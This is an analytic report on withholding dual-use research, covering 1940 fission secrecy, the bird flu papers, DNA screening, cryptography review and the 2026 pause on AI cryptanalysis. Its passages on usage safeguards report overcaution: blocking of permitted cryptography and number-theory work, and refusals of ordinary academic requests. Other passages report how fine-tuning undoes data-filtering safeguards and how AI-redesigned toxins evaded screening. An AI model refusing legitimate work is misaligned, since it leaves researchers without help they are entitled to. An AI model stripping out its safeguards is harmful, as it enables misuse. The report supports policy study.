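That spring Fermi and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, discovered that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this quiet, but a senior colleague persuaded him to. German scientists later wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, so they turned to heavy water and never got enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The measurement is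 the best example of a withheld result that mattered, though the German project also had far less money and industry behind it than the American one.

Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin organized the voluntary system of 1940. Around the start of June he began writing to journal editors on behalf of a scientific committee he chaired. On June 15 two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium because they had not seen its connection to fission. Protests from other physicists helped to settle the argument in favor of secrecy. Editors agreed to send Breit their papers on fission, and his committee cleared the harmless ones and circulated the rest to a limited number of researchers. Breit promised to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and a tribute to the authors' public spirit. Within weeks he had stopped all sensitive American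 publication on fission without government help.

Secrecy mainly hurt authors. Louis Turner of Princeton had explained in May 1940 how a reactor could produce plutonium, but his paper did not appear until 1946. Szilard had suggested paying young physicists who gave up publications, because they had not yet established their reputations. Secrecy also drew attention to the research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission, guessed the reason and urged Stalin to start a bomb project.

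### Born secret

After the war, Congress replaced voluntary secrecy with law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nearly all information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never seen a government document. Lawyers call this information "born secret", and it stays secret until the government declassifies it. No comparable US law covers biology or AI.

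The government tested this rule against a magazine in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had worked out the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb from public sources and interviews, and *The Progressive*, a small political monthly, planned to print his article. In March a federal judge ordered the magazine not to publish. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by another amateur that contained much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue.

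The injunction delayed the article for more than six months, but it also gave the article far more publicity than it would otherwise have had. By suing, the government also confirmed that Morland was on the right track. No higher court decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional. A reader still could not have built a hydrogen bomb without a fission bomb to set it off, and a fission bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which governments guard.

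### From Asilomar to bird flu

Biologists' best-known act of restraint restricted experiments rather than publication. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues around the world to pause certain work that combined DNA from different organisms. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference center in California. They agreed to resume most of the experiments with precautions matched to the risk and to postpone the most dangerous ones.

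The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on this approach in 1976 and relaxed them as the feared accidents did not happen. NIH did not propose a replacement until August 2026, in its *Request for Comment* (2026). The pause delayed some research by months and a few kinds by years. But the organizers of Asilomar were concerned with accidents and left biological weapons off the agenda, so the meeting is a weak precedent for reviewing papers for misuse.

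The bird flu papers of 2011 are a much closer precedent. The H5N1 virus has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passes from one person to another. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered it so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for humans in flu research. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

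The US government sent both papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts. In 2005 the board had cleared papers on the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus, but in December 2011 it asked the journals to leave out details, which it had never done before. It wanted the papers to report that H5N1 could become transmissible among mammals without explaining how to make it so. MDedge reports that the board objected mainly to the methods sections. The request was not binding, but NIH agreed with it and both journals held the papers back, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*.

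The board reversed itself on March 30, 2012, after the authors revised their papers and presented more data. It also heard new evidence about the virus in the wild and a classified security briefing. Members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some corrections.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons. They no longer thought the papers would let anyone do harm in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly deadly and transmissible through the air. Knowing the genetic changes might help health officials recognize a dangerous strain in birds or people. The majority also feared that countries with outbreaks would think the United States was hiding information they needed and stop cooperating on flu.

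The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's virus appeared to be as deadly as the original and that his paper would immediately help someone who wanted to misuse it. They also doubted the benefits, because existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread. The two sides disagreed about what someone could make with the paper, which a review should be able to establish, even though they had read the same manuscripts and questioned the authors in person. Reviewers of AI papers usually have much less information and should expect similar disagreements.

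The board called for a secure way to share sensitive results with people who needed them for public health, but nobody had built one by 2012, and the idea raised difficult legal questions. The remaining options were to publish the details to everyone or withhold them from almost everyone, including health officials in countries with outbreaks.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, seven or eight months after submission. Ordinary peer review would have taken part of that time. The dispute delayed later research for longer. In January 2012, leading flu scientists announced a 60-day pause in experiments of this kind, but the pause lasted a year.

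### US policy from 2012 to 2026

The board had also argued that reviewers should look for dual-use problems early in a project, not when a manuscript is ready. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September 2011, before the board saw his paper. On March 29, 2012, the government introduced reviews of federally funded work on a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. In 2014 it required universities to conduct their own reviews and stopped funding some experiments that could make flu and related threats more dangerous. New rules replaced the funding ban in 2017.

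A policy issued in May 2024 combined these rules. It had one category for dual-use research of concern and another, with stricter review, for research that might make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic. It was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful, and called for a new policy within 120 days.

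The replacement came more than ten months late. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated July 20, 2026, bans federal funding for research that could have serious consequences and is likely to produce any of seven outcomes. These include making a biological agent spread more easily, changing which species it infects, and reviving an extinct agent. The policy covers any biological agent, not just those on a list. Under it, the government could probably no longer fund the bird flu experiments.

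Researchers must declare in writing whether a proposal might fall under the ban. An independent body reviews possible cases and is supposed to reach a recommendation within 90 days. It can also audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which researchers report no concern. Researchers or their institutions can lose up to five years of federal life-sciences funding for breaking the rules.

The policy is much less strict about publication. It only suggests that journals consider reviewing such papers more strictly than usual, and asks authors to describe their precautions if a journal asks. It also mostly exempts purely computational work, including AI models that design new biological agents, but the ban applies once someone proposes to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that a group of federal agencies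 will monitor AI in biology instead.

Critics object that the policy's definitions are vague. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for tighter control, thinks it could be too lax or too strict, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall sees it as an attempt to scare scientists away from infectious disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota, that the government should pay for safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work (CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

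The suspension that began in 2025 partly supports these complaints. Huxiu reports that the suspension stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. It continues until agencies have set up the review body, which the policy required by October 18, 2026, and issued guidance, which was due by November 17.

### AI-designed toxins and DNA screening

Biologists can order custom DNA from companies, many of which compare each order with a database of dangerous genes. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a report on tests of this screening, calls DNA synthesis a key choke point, because a design on a computer cannot hurt anyone until somebody makes it.

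In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and two colleagues found a gap in this screening. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that they used AI to redesign the toxin ricin and sent the sequences to four DNA companies to test their screening software. Nearly all of the sequences passed. At a workshop that October, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council advised the researchers against distributing their paper.

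The researchers spent the next two years working with the companies on a fix. They generated more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins to test the software, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. After the companies updated the software, it caught 97 percent of the most dangerous sequences, GlobalSpec reports. Nobody made the proteins, so it is unclear how many would have worked. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues published the results in *Science* on October 2, 2025, as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*.

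This was coordinated disclosure, much as computer security researchers practice it, but with a far longer delay. It worked because a small number of companies could install the fix, though it does nothing about companies that do not screen their orders. One scientist told the Science Media Centre that predicting which entirely new proteins are dangerous will be a bigger challenge, since current software looks for known ones.

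*Science* also let the team keep the riskiest data and code out of the paper and leave them with IBBIS, an international biosecurity organization based in Geneva. The biosecurity board did not have this option in 2012. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by how much harm it could do. Researchers who want access must say who they are and what they plan to do, and approved users sign agreements on how they will handle the material. The arrangement includes money to keep the service running and a procedure for releasing material that is no longer dangerous. Other scientists can still check the work, but they depend on IBBIS to judge their requests fairly.

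AI researchers could copy this approach for hazardous datasets and code. It suits material that a few hundred specialists need, but it would be much harder to run for a popular language model with millions of potential users.

### Viral data left out of Evo 2

Evo 2 is an AI model trained on DNA that can predict the effects of genetic changes and write new sequences. The Arc Institute, a research organization in California, released it with open weights in 2025. To make misuse harder, the developers trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes people, other animals and plants. The finished model performed poorly on those viruses, as intended.

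Leaving data out of training has not protected well against people willing to train the model further. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that fine-tuning could quickly restore some of the missing knowledge. They also found useful signals about viruses in the model before any further training, and concluded that leaving out data is not enough by itself.

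Tests on Evo 2 could not show how well it would have performed if its developers had included the viruses in its training data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) therefore trained matching sets of protein models with and without viral data. Leaving out the data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses but hardly affected performance on other proteins, and the effect grew with model size. Fine-tuning on the missing data then restored the lost performance at little cost, even in the largest model.

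Maiwald and colleagues call leaving out training data moderately effective but not durable. A misuser still needs suitable data and some skill in machine learning, so the omission may stop casual users. Earlier research on language models found that it is harder to undo than safeguards added after training. But an open-weight developer who relies on it is assuming that nobody with modest skills and a small budget will want the missing ability.

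### How AI differs

| | Fission in 1939–1940 | Dangerous pathogens | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the leading work | A few laboratories | Specialized laboratories with secure facilities | A few companies for the largest models, thousands of groups for methods |
| What a misuser needs besides the published work | Uranium and heavy industry | Biological materials and laboratory skill | Chips, and much less computing power if the weights are public |
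| Who can cut off funding | Universities and a few patrons | Governments, for most academic work | Mainly the companies themselves |
| How quickly defenses can arrive | No real defense | Months or years, if at all | Days for some software flaws, perhaps never for voice cloning |

Szilard's plan was conceivable because there were few laboratories. Only one other group was doing an experiment like Joliot's in early 1939, and nearly every important American physics paper went through a single editor. No editor has that position in AI, where many authors post their papers online themselves. The few companies that train the largest models could make a pact more easily, but it would have the same weakness as Szilard's, because a single developer could defeat it by releasing comparable weights.

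After research in biology or nuclear physics is published, governments can still limit its misuse by controlling physical materials. They can guard plutonium, license laboratories that hold dangerous viruses and ask DNA companies to check their orders. Someone who wants to misuse AI for fraud or hacking needs no comparable material except chips, and an ordinary gaming card can run small models.

Funding gives the US government its strongest influence over biologists. NIH had paid for both bird flu studies, and few universities would risk losing federal money for five years. AI companies pay for most of their own research, so a similar threat would have little effect on them. Even in biology, the 2026 policy cannot ban privately funded experiments, which its drafters say would take new legislation.

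Secrecy is more attractive in biology than in software because defenses are slower. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, so publishing details about them helps defenders less. But slow defenses are also a reason to warn people early, as the majority on the biosecurity board argued about flu surveillance. A rule copied unchanged from biology would also delay AI research on software flaws that companies can fix quickly.

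### Two readings of the record

Supporters of review can argue that it has done science little harm because it rarely blocked anything. Both bird flu papers appeared within eight months, and genetic engineering grew into a large industry after Asilomar. If AI reviewers behaved like the biosecurity board, most authors would never hear from them, and the rest would usually lose a few months.

Critics can use the same record to argue that review has achieved little, since anyone can now read the bird flu papers and the article on the hydrogen bomb. If dangerous work nearly always becomes public eventually, review takes a lot of effort without protecting anyone.

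Counting blocked papers misses much of the damage to research, including the 40 projects that the government suspended in 2025, the year that flu scientists lost, and any students who chose a safer subject. That damage came from stopping experiments, a much stronger measure than reviewing papers. The count also misses benefits, because nobody can know whether a delay or an omission ever discouraged an attacker. Nobody is known to have used the bird flu papers to cause harm, but that could mean either that they were harmless or that the world has been lucky.

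The critics are mostly right about the bird flu papers and *The Progressive*. No one in either case was preparing a defense that would be ready by a certain date, so a delay of a few months could not have made publication much safer. Withholding did more good in the other two cases. In 1940 physicists wanted to keep their results from one enemy during a war, and they controlled nearly all the American research. The toxin researchers wanted to give a few companies time to update their software.

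## Review and withholding of cryptography research

Cryptographers routinely publish ways to break codes, because people trust a code only after many experts have tried and failed to break it. The NSA, the US agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, has worried since the 1970s that published research also helps foreign governments. At first it sought to review papers before publication. The dispute resumed in 2026, when AI models began to find weaknesses that human experts had missed.

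### The NSA and academic cryptographers

Governments did nearly all serious cryptography in secret until 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography. Each user has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages to that user, and a private key that decrypts them. This lets strangers communicate secretly without first meeting to exchange a key. In 1977 three researchers at MIT devised RSA, a practical version that still protects much of the internet.

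That July, Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, to warn that authors who presented cryptography papers at international meetings might be breaking arms-export law. The NSA said he had acted on his own. Stanford's lawyers thought the university could defend a professor more easily than a student. So at a conference in October, Hellman presented two students' results while they stood beside him, and the government prosecuted no one.

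The government could also bar an inventor from disclosing an invention, without a trial, by placing a secrecy order on the patent application. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received such an order for an encryption device. His university protested, and the government withdrew the order within months.

Bobby Inman, who became the NSA's director in 1977, wanted a more regular arrangement. At his urging, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. The NSA would have liked a law that required review. In February 1981 the group instead recommended a voluntary scheme, as an experiment:

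1. The NSA would invite authors to send it their cryptography manuscripts before publication.
2. If it wanted something changed or left out, it would say so promptly and explain why, as far as secrecy allowed.
3. An author who disagreed could take the case to a committee of five. The NSA's director would appoint two members, and the president's science adviser would choose three from the National Academy of Sciences' nominees.
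4. The author and the journal would then decide for themselves whether to publish.

Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He called the NSA's effort unnecessary and chilling, and thought restraints would weaken the codes that businesses and private citizens needed. In his view, the agency could do its job by staying ahead of other countries.

Some cryptographers sent in their papers, and the NSA seldom asked for changes. Others ignored the scheme without penalty. It therefore did little harm to science, but it could not have stopped anyone determined to publish. Gregory Breit's voluntary system for nuclear physics had worked much better in 1940, when the physicists shared a fear of Germany and a fellow physicist ran the reviews. Cryptographers in 1981 had no such common enemy, and many distrusted the NSA.

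### NSDD-189 and the Bernstein case

In September 1985 President Ronald Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which later administrations reaffirmed. Under the directive, the results of federally funded fundamental research, meaning work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, should stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires secrecy, the government should formally classify the work, and agencies should consider whether to classify it before they award funding. They may not impose lesser restrictions unless a law provides for them.

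The directive gives university scientists a clear rule, but it does little for AI companies, which pay for most of their own research.

As a mathematics student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. The State Department told him he needed an arms-export license, and in 1995 he challenged the export rules in court. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel held in 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment. She later ruled that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Its faults included that officials had no firm deadline for a decision and that applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. A federal appeals court agreed with her, two to one, in May 1999.

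The appeals court withdrew its opinion in Bernstein's favor within months so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the export rules before the rehearing. The opinion therefore never became binding precedent, although another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

A rule that forced private researchers to get government clearance before working on the theory of codes would probably face a similar challenge. But a company that agrees to a request to stop its research has no reason to sue, so no judge will ask whether the request was justified.

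### Google's zero-knowledge disclosure

In March 2026 Google tried to warn people about an attack on elliptic-curve cryptography without revealing how to carry it out. This public-key method protects Bitcoin and most other cryptocurrencies. Calculating a public key from a private one is easy, but an ordinary computer would take impossibly long to derive the private key from the public one. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could do it quickly. The size needed depends on the circuit, which is the list of operations the computer performs.

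Babbush and Neven, who lead Google's quantum computing work, announced on March 31 that their team had designed much more efficient circuits. A machine with fewer than 500,000 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could run the attack in minutes. That is about a twentieth of the size in earlier estimates, but still far larger than any existing quantum computer. Google wanted cryptocurrency developers to take the estimate seriously and start replacing their codes, but it did not want to publish the circuits.

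It published a zero-knowledge proof instead, which shows that a claim is true without revealing the information behind it. The proof concerned a circuit that adds points on an elliptic curve, a step the attack repeats many times. It worked roughly as follows:

1. Google published a hash of the secret circuit, so that it could not substitute a different one later.
2. It wrote a checking program that ran the circuit on many test inputs, compared the answers with the correct ones, and counted the qubits and operations. An ordinary computer can run these tests because this part of the attack is plain arithmetic.
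3. The program derived the test inputs from the circuit itself, so Google could not simply pick inputs on which the circuit happened to work.
4. Special software ran the program and produced a short mathematical proof that it had run correctly and that the circuit had passed.
5. Anyone could then verify the proof without seeing the circuit.

Testing cannot show that a circuit is right on every input, but it can make serious errors very unlikely. If a circuit fails on a fraction *p* of inputs, its chance of passing *n* random tests is

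(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

For example, a circuit that was wrong 1 percent of the time would pass 1,000 tests only about once in 23,000 attempts.

In April the security company Trail of Bits found errors in the checking program and used them to forge a proof that the verification software accepted. The forgery claimed a better circuit than Google's, though no such circuit existed. A zero-knowledge proof shows only that a program ran as written, not that the program checks what it should, so the mathematics was not at fault. Google's circuits were real, but for about two weeks outsiders had relied on a proof that a dishonest team could have faked.

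The secret did not last long either. About two months after Google's announcement, the French cryptographer André Schrottenloher published circuits of similar efficiency. By announcing how small a circuit could be, Google had told other experts that a better design existed and roughly how good it was. Such information often helps in mathematics because people can see which problem is worth their time.

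Craig Gidney, who co-wrote the Google paper, has since concluded that open publication is better, and he has good grounds. Nobody could have misused the circuits in 2026, because nobody had a machine to run them on. Secrecy also kept other researchers from checking the design line by line or improving it, and skeptics in the cryptocurrency business had to trust a complicated proof instead of reading a circuit.

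Zero-knowledge proofs remain promising for results that people could misuse immediately. An AI company could use one to prove to a software maker that it can break the maker's product, without handing over a working attack. But the method works only for claims that a program can test, so a company could not easily use it to prove that a new model is dangerous or that a new way to clone voices will fool a bank's customers.

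### The HAWK attack

Anthropic handled its first important codebreaking results more openly. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Such schemes let a browser check that a website is genuine. HAWK was a candidate in a NIST competition to find signatures that quantum computers could not forge, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

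The model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. It did so by finding a hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics. Earlier researchers had proved that this symmetry would make an attack possible, but they did not know whether anyone could find it. The person supervising Claude knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

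The attack cut the expected work of breaking HAWK's smallest version by a factor of 67 million, from 2<sup>64</sup> operations to 2<sup>38</sup>. If each operation took a billionth of a second, the time needed would fall from 585 years to under five minutes. Larger versions were still impractical to break, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to regain its strength, which removed much of its appeal.

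Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the flaw in June, gave advance copies to the US government and to companies, and published the full method with working code on July 28. The designers withdrew the scheme the next day. Coordinated disclosure worked here because nobody was using HAWK yet, so nobody had to replace it. NIST runs its competitions in public to find such flaws before adoption. Anthropic points out that researchers completely broke an earlier candidate, SIKE, in an hour on a laptop.

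The second result shows why reviewing such work can be slow. Claude also improved an attack on a version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data, that had been weakened from ten rounds of scrambling to seven. Finding the method took a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, called the result a small increment. An attacker would first have to obtain 2<sup>105</sup> messages encrypted with the victim's key, which is impossible in practice. A government reviewer without expertise in cryptography might have thought that AI had nearly broken AES.

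In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Green also says there could not be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is already choosing new ones. Weaknesses that AI finds now can still influence that choice.

Anthropic's announcement ended with a harder case, saying researchers should consider what to do if a model found a weakness in a code that people already relied on.

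### How long a discovery stays secret

Cryptography offers some unusually clear examples of how long a withheld discovery stays secret, because governments and companies have later revealed what they knew.

| Discovery | First known to | Others published it | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method behind RSA | GCHQ, Britain's codebreaking agency, in 1973 | MIT researchers in 1977 | 4 years |
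| Differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers | IBM, by 1974 | Israeli researchers around 1990 | About 16 years |
| Efficient quantum circuits for attacking elliptic curves | Google, which announced them in March 2026 | Schrottenloher | About 2 months after the announcement |

IBM kept differential cryptanalysis secret at the NSA's request. Its engineers had already designed the company's cipher to resist the technique, so secrecy protected American codebreaking without weakening that cipher. Designers elsewhere kept making ciphers that the technique could break. This is the best precedent for the NSA's position, but few people outside governments studied ciphers in the 1970s.

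AI has made research results less likely to stay secret for long. In October 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how much time computers need to solve certain logic problems. OpenAI released its refutation on October 26. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* reports that an internal Anthropic model had found the core of Anthropic's refutation on October 16, with no human input. Lance Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. If either company had withheld its result, the secret would probably have lasted only weeks.

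This is one case, and both companies are American leaders with models of similar strength, so it provides less evidence about how soon a laboratory with weaker models would make the same discovery. Raschka's three-month gap between open-weight and closed models comes from benchmarks of released models, but the latest cryptographic findings came from unreleased ones. A secret might therefore last somewhat longer than three months, unless someone stole it.

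### The warning of December 2026

On December 2, 2026, the NSA advised the operators of US national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Post-quantum codes run on ordinary computers but rely on different mathematics, which quantum computers are not expected to defeat. According to the text quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), AI companies had told the government about discoveries that affected some codes in use. The NSA added that adversaries were already storing encrypted information to read later.

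Apple, Microsoft, Google and five other companies backed the call the same night and urged organizations to switch as soon as possible. Officials did not say which codes were weak. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected.

Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that officials also said there was no immediate threat, and British officials agreed. The warning still caused alarm. Bitcoin fell sharply, and Google and Mozilla sped up their own moves to newer codes.

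By then, news outlets were reporting that the NSA wanted more than a faster migration. The Information reported on November 30 that OpenAI had paused some cryptography work, and The New York Times reported on December 3 that OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped such work at the NSA's request. According to *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026), the Financial Times reported a day later that the agency wanted further work left to small teams that cooperated with it.

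In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the flaws were in the underlying mathematics, had always existed, and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies said they had promptly reported the flaws to the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They were withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and adding safeguards to prevent both their commercial and internal models from helping develop new attacks.

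The statement did not mention a pause. It cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

Reuters published the most detailed account of the NSA's plans on December 6, and Geo News carried it as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Two anonymous sources said the agency was considering security clearances for AI industry workers doing sensitive cryptography work. They said it might also require a first look at significant codebreaking results and limit what commercial users could do with AI models. According to the sources, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused research at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal rules, who would enforce them or how widely they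 would apply.

Axios gave a slightly different account the same day, in an article that interstice (2026) reposted as *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. Axios also reported that the administration had asked for a pause, but was unsure whether every company had complied. According to Axios, the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials feared that China might steal the work.

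The NSA responded on December 8 that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and was helping AI companies defend themselves against foreign spies, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). This statement did not fully deny the reports. The agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research, as DiMolfetta (2026) points out in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*.

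OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came closer to confirming them. He said on a podcast on December 6 that the government had "correctly" decided that it should control how such research proceeds and who sees the results. The weaknesses and the call to migrate are therefore officially confirmed. The pause is well supported but unconfirmed, and reports of the proposed rules come from anonymous sources.

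### New limits on model users

Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*, published on December 8, prohibits people from using Claude to solve the mathematical problems that widely used cryptography relies on, or to develop new or better ways to break that cryptography. The safeguards apply to every customer, including those in Anthropic's verification program for cybersecurity work.

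People may still use Claude to add encryption to an app or find programming errors in cryptographic software. But Anthropic accepts that the safeguards may block some permitted work, including the design of new codes and research in number theory and computational complexity. It expects them to affect less than 0.006 percent of sessions on its Opus model. That figure is reassuring for customers in general, but it doesn't show how often the safeguards will stop a cryptographer, who may need this kind of help every day.

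The safeguards also cover attacks on the post-quantum codes that the NSA wants everyone to adopt. This protects those codes if they have a serious weakness, but it also makes such a weakness harder for independent researchers to find before billions of devices depend on the codes.

### The case for restriction

The main argument for restriction is that deployed cryptography takes years to replace. Unlike a flaw in one company's program, a flaw in the mathematics of a public-key code affects browsers, bank cards, cars and power stations from thousands of manufacturers. Some old equipment cannot be updated at all, so a 90-day deadline would not give everyone time to respond.

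The history of MD5, a method for computing hashes, supports this concern. In 2004 researchers showed how to make two different files with the same MD5 hash, which should have ended its use for security. Despite public warnings, some important systems still used MD5 eight years later, when investigators discovered Flame, a spying program that had exploited the same kind of weakness to pass itself off as genuine Microsoft software.

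Replacing a code also does not protect messages already sent with it. Someone who recorded encrypted traffic in 2026 could decrypt it years later if the attack became public, even if the sender and recipient had since switched to a new code. This makes cryptographic attacks more like dangerous pathogens than software flaws, because some of the harm would remain after the defense was in place.

Even a short delay could be valuable. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum codes in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. If the methods stay secret for six months, companies that move this fast will be mostly safe before others discover them. Slower organizations will still be exposed, but the delay reduces the number of systems an attacker can reach.

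Grubbs reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, went further on December 8, proposing that governments and national laboratories might keep certain dangerous AI capabilities, such as the ability to break encryption, to themselves.

These arguments apply most strongly to attack methods. A company that withholds a working attack but tells everyone to switch still gives defenders most of what they need. The arguments are weaker as reasons to stop looking for new weaknesses, because nobody can warn defenders about a weakness that no friendly researcher has found.

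### The critics' case

Paul Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate but thinks broad restrictions would be disastrous. Engineers need AI to identify vulnerable systems and design replacements, so blocking their requests could slow the migration the government wants. He says colleagues are already getting refusals for ordinary academic work that the same models would have helped with a few weeks earlier.

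He also thinks large companies such as Google and Oracle could probably negotiate access to less restricted models, while start-ups and independent researchers could not. He expects some academics to move abroad and others to join AI companies and do research that they could never publish. He fears that the NSA could eventually gain the control over public cryptography that it has sought for half a century.

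Clearances would cause a particular problem for foreign researchers, who make up much of the field. One of Reuters' sources said that some of them might find their own work classified and lose the right to see it. Companies would have to seek exemptions or leave the work to Americans. The 1981 scheme had none of these effects:

| | 1981 scheme | Reported proposals of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who would take part | Authors who chose to | People in the AI industry, with limits on commercial users |
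| What the NSA would see | Finished manuscripts | Significant findings, before anyone else |
| Whether researchers could refuse | Yes | Unclear |
| Who would settle disagreements | A committee of five | Not reported |

Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, doubts that the NSA is the right body to judge. In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026), he recalls the Clipper chip and the later case of Dual_EC_DRBG, a NIST standard for generating random numbers. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 indicated that the NSA had secretly influenced the standard. Cryptographers had already shown that whoever chose certain constants in it could predict its output and break codes that relied on it. NIST later withdrew the standard.

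This history matters most for the proposed first look, because an agency that both breaks and protects codes has a reason to keep a new weakness to itself for a while. The government already has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose software flaws its agencies discover, but most of those decisions are secret. A first look would be easier to defend if the NSA had a short deadline and someone outside the agency ruled on any request for a longer delay.

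The critics' other main argument is that researchers elsewhere will make the same discoveries. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would freely do the research Americans could not, and that nobody can keep a monopoly over mathematics. If the American lead is only about three months, the nearly two months Anthropic has reportedly lost would use up most of it. But rivals would catch up only in research they pursue, and a pause does not undo the discoveries American companies have already made.

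Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that testing codes makes them stronger. She helped invent zero-knowledge proofs, and she has a commercial interest as co-founder of a company that sells cryptographic technology. The record supports her on new codes, since public attacks eliminated SIKE and HAWK before anyone depended on them. A pause on such work in 2025 might have left HAWK's flaw for an adversary to find.

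Castro would preserve open research and rely on coordinated disclosure. HAWK is a good model for codes that are still candidates. For codes already in use, disclosure has to reach many more people, including standards bodies, browser makers and the operators of critical systems, and each extra recipient makes a leak more likely.

*AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the current US strategy as a pause and cryptic announcements that urge people to upgrade. A more open version could keep the attack methods secret for a fixed period while letting vetted researchers in any country test the replacement codes with the best models. It would also need a date for deciding whether to publish. In 1940, Breit promised eventual publication, but the joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI gives no date for releasing their methods.

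## Releasing or restricting model weights

Anthropic and OpenAI could keep their codebreaking methods secret and still warn everyone to change codes. A developer cannot separate a model's defensive uses from its offensive ones in this way, because the same weights help both defenders and attackers find software flaws. The developer can publish the weights, keep them private and sell access, or choose something in between. Openness advocates object more strongly to restricting weights than to reviewing papers, because many people who never read research papers depend on open-weight models.

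### From closed service to open weights

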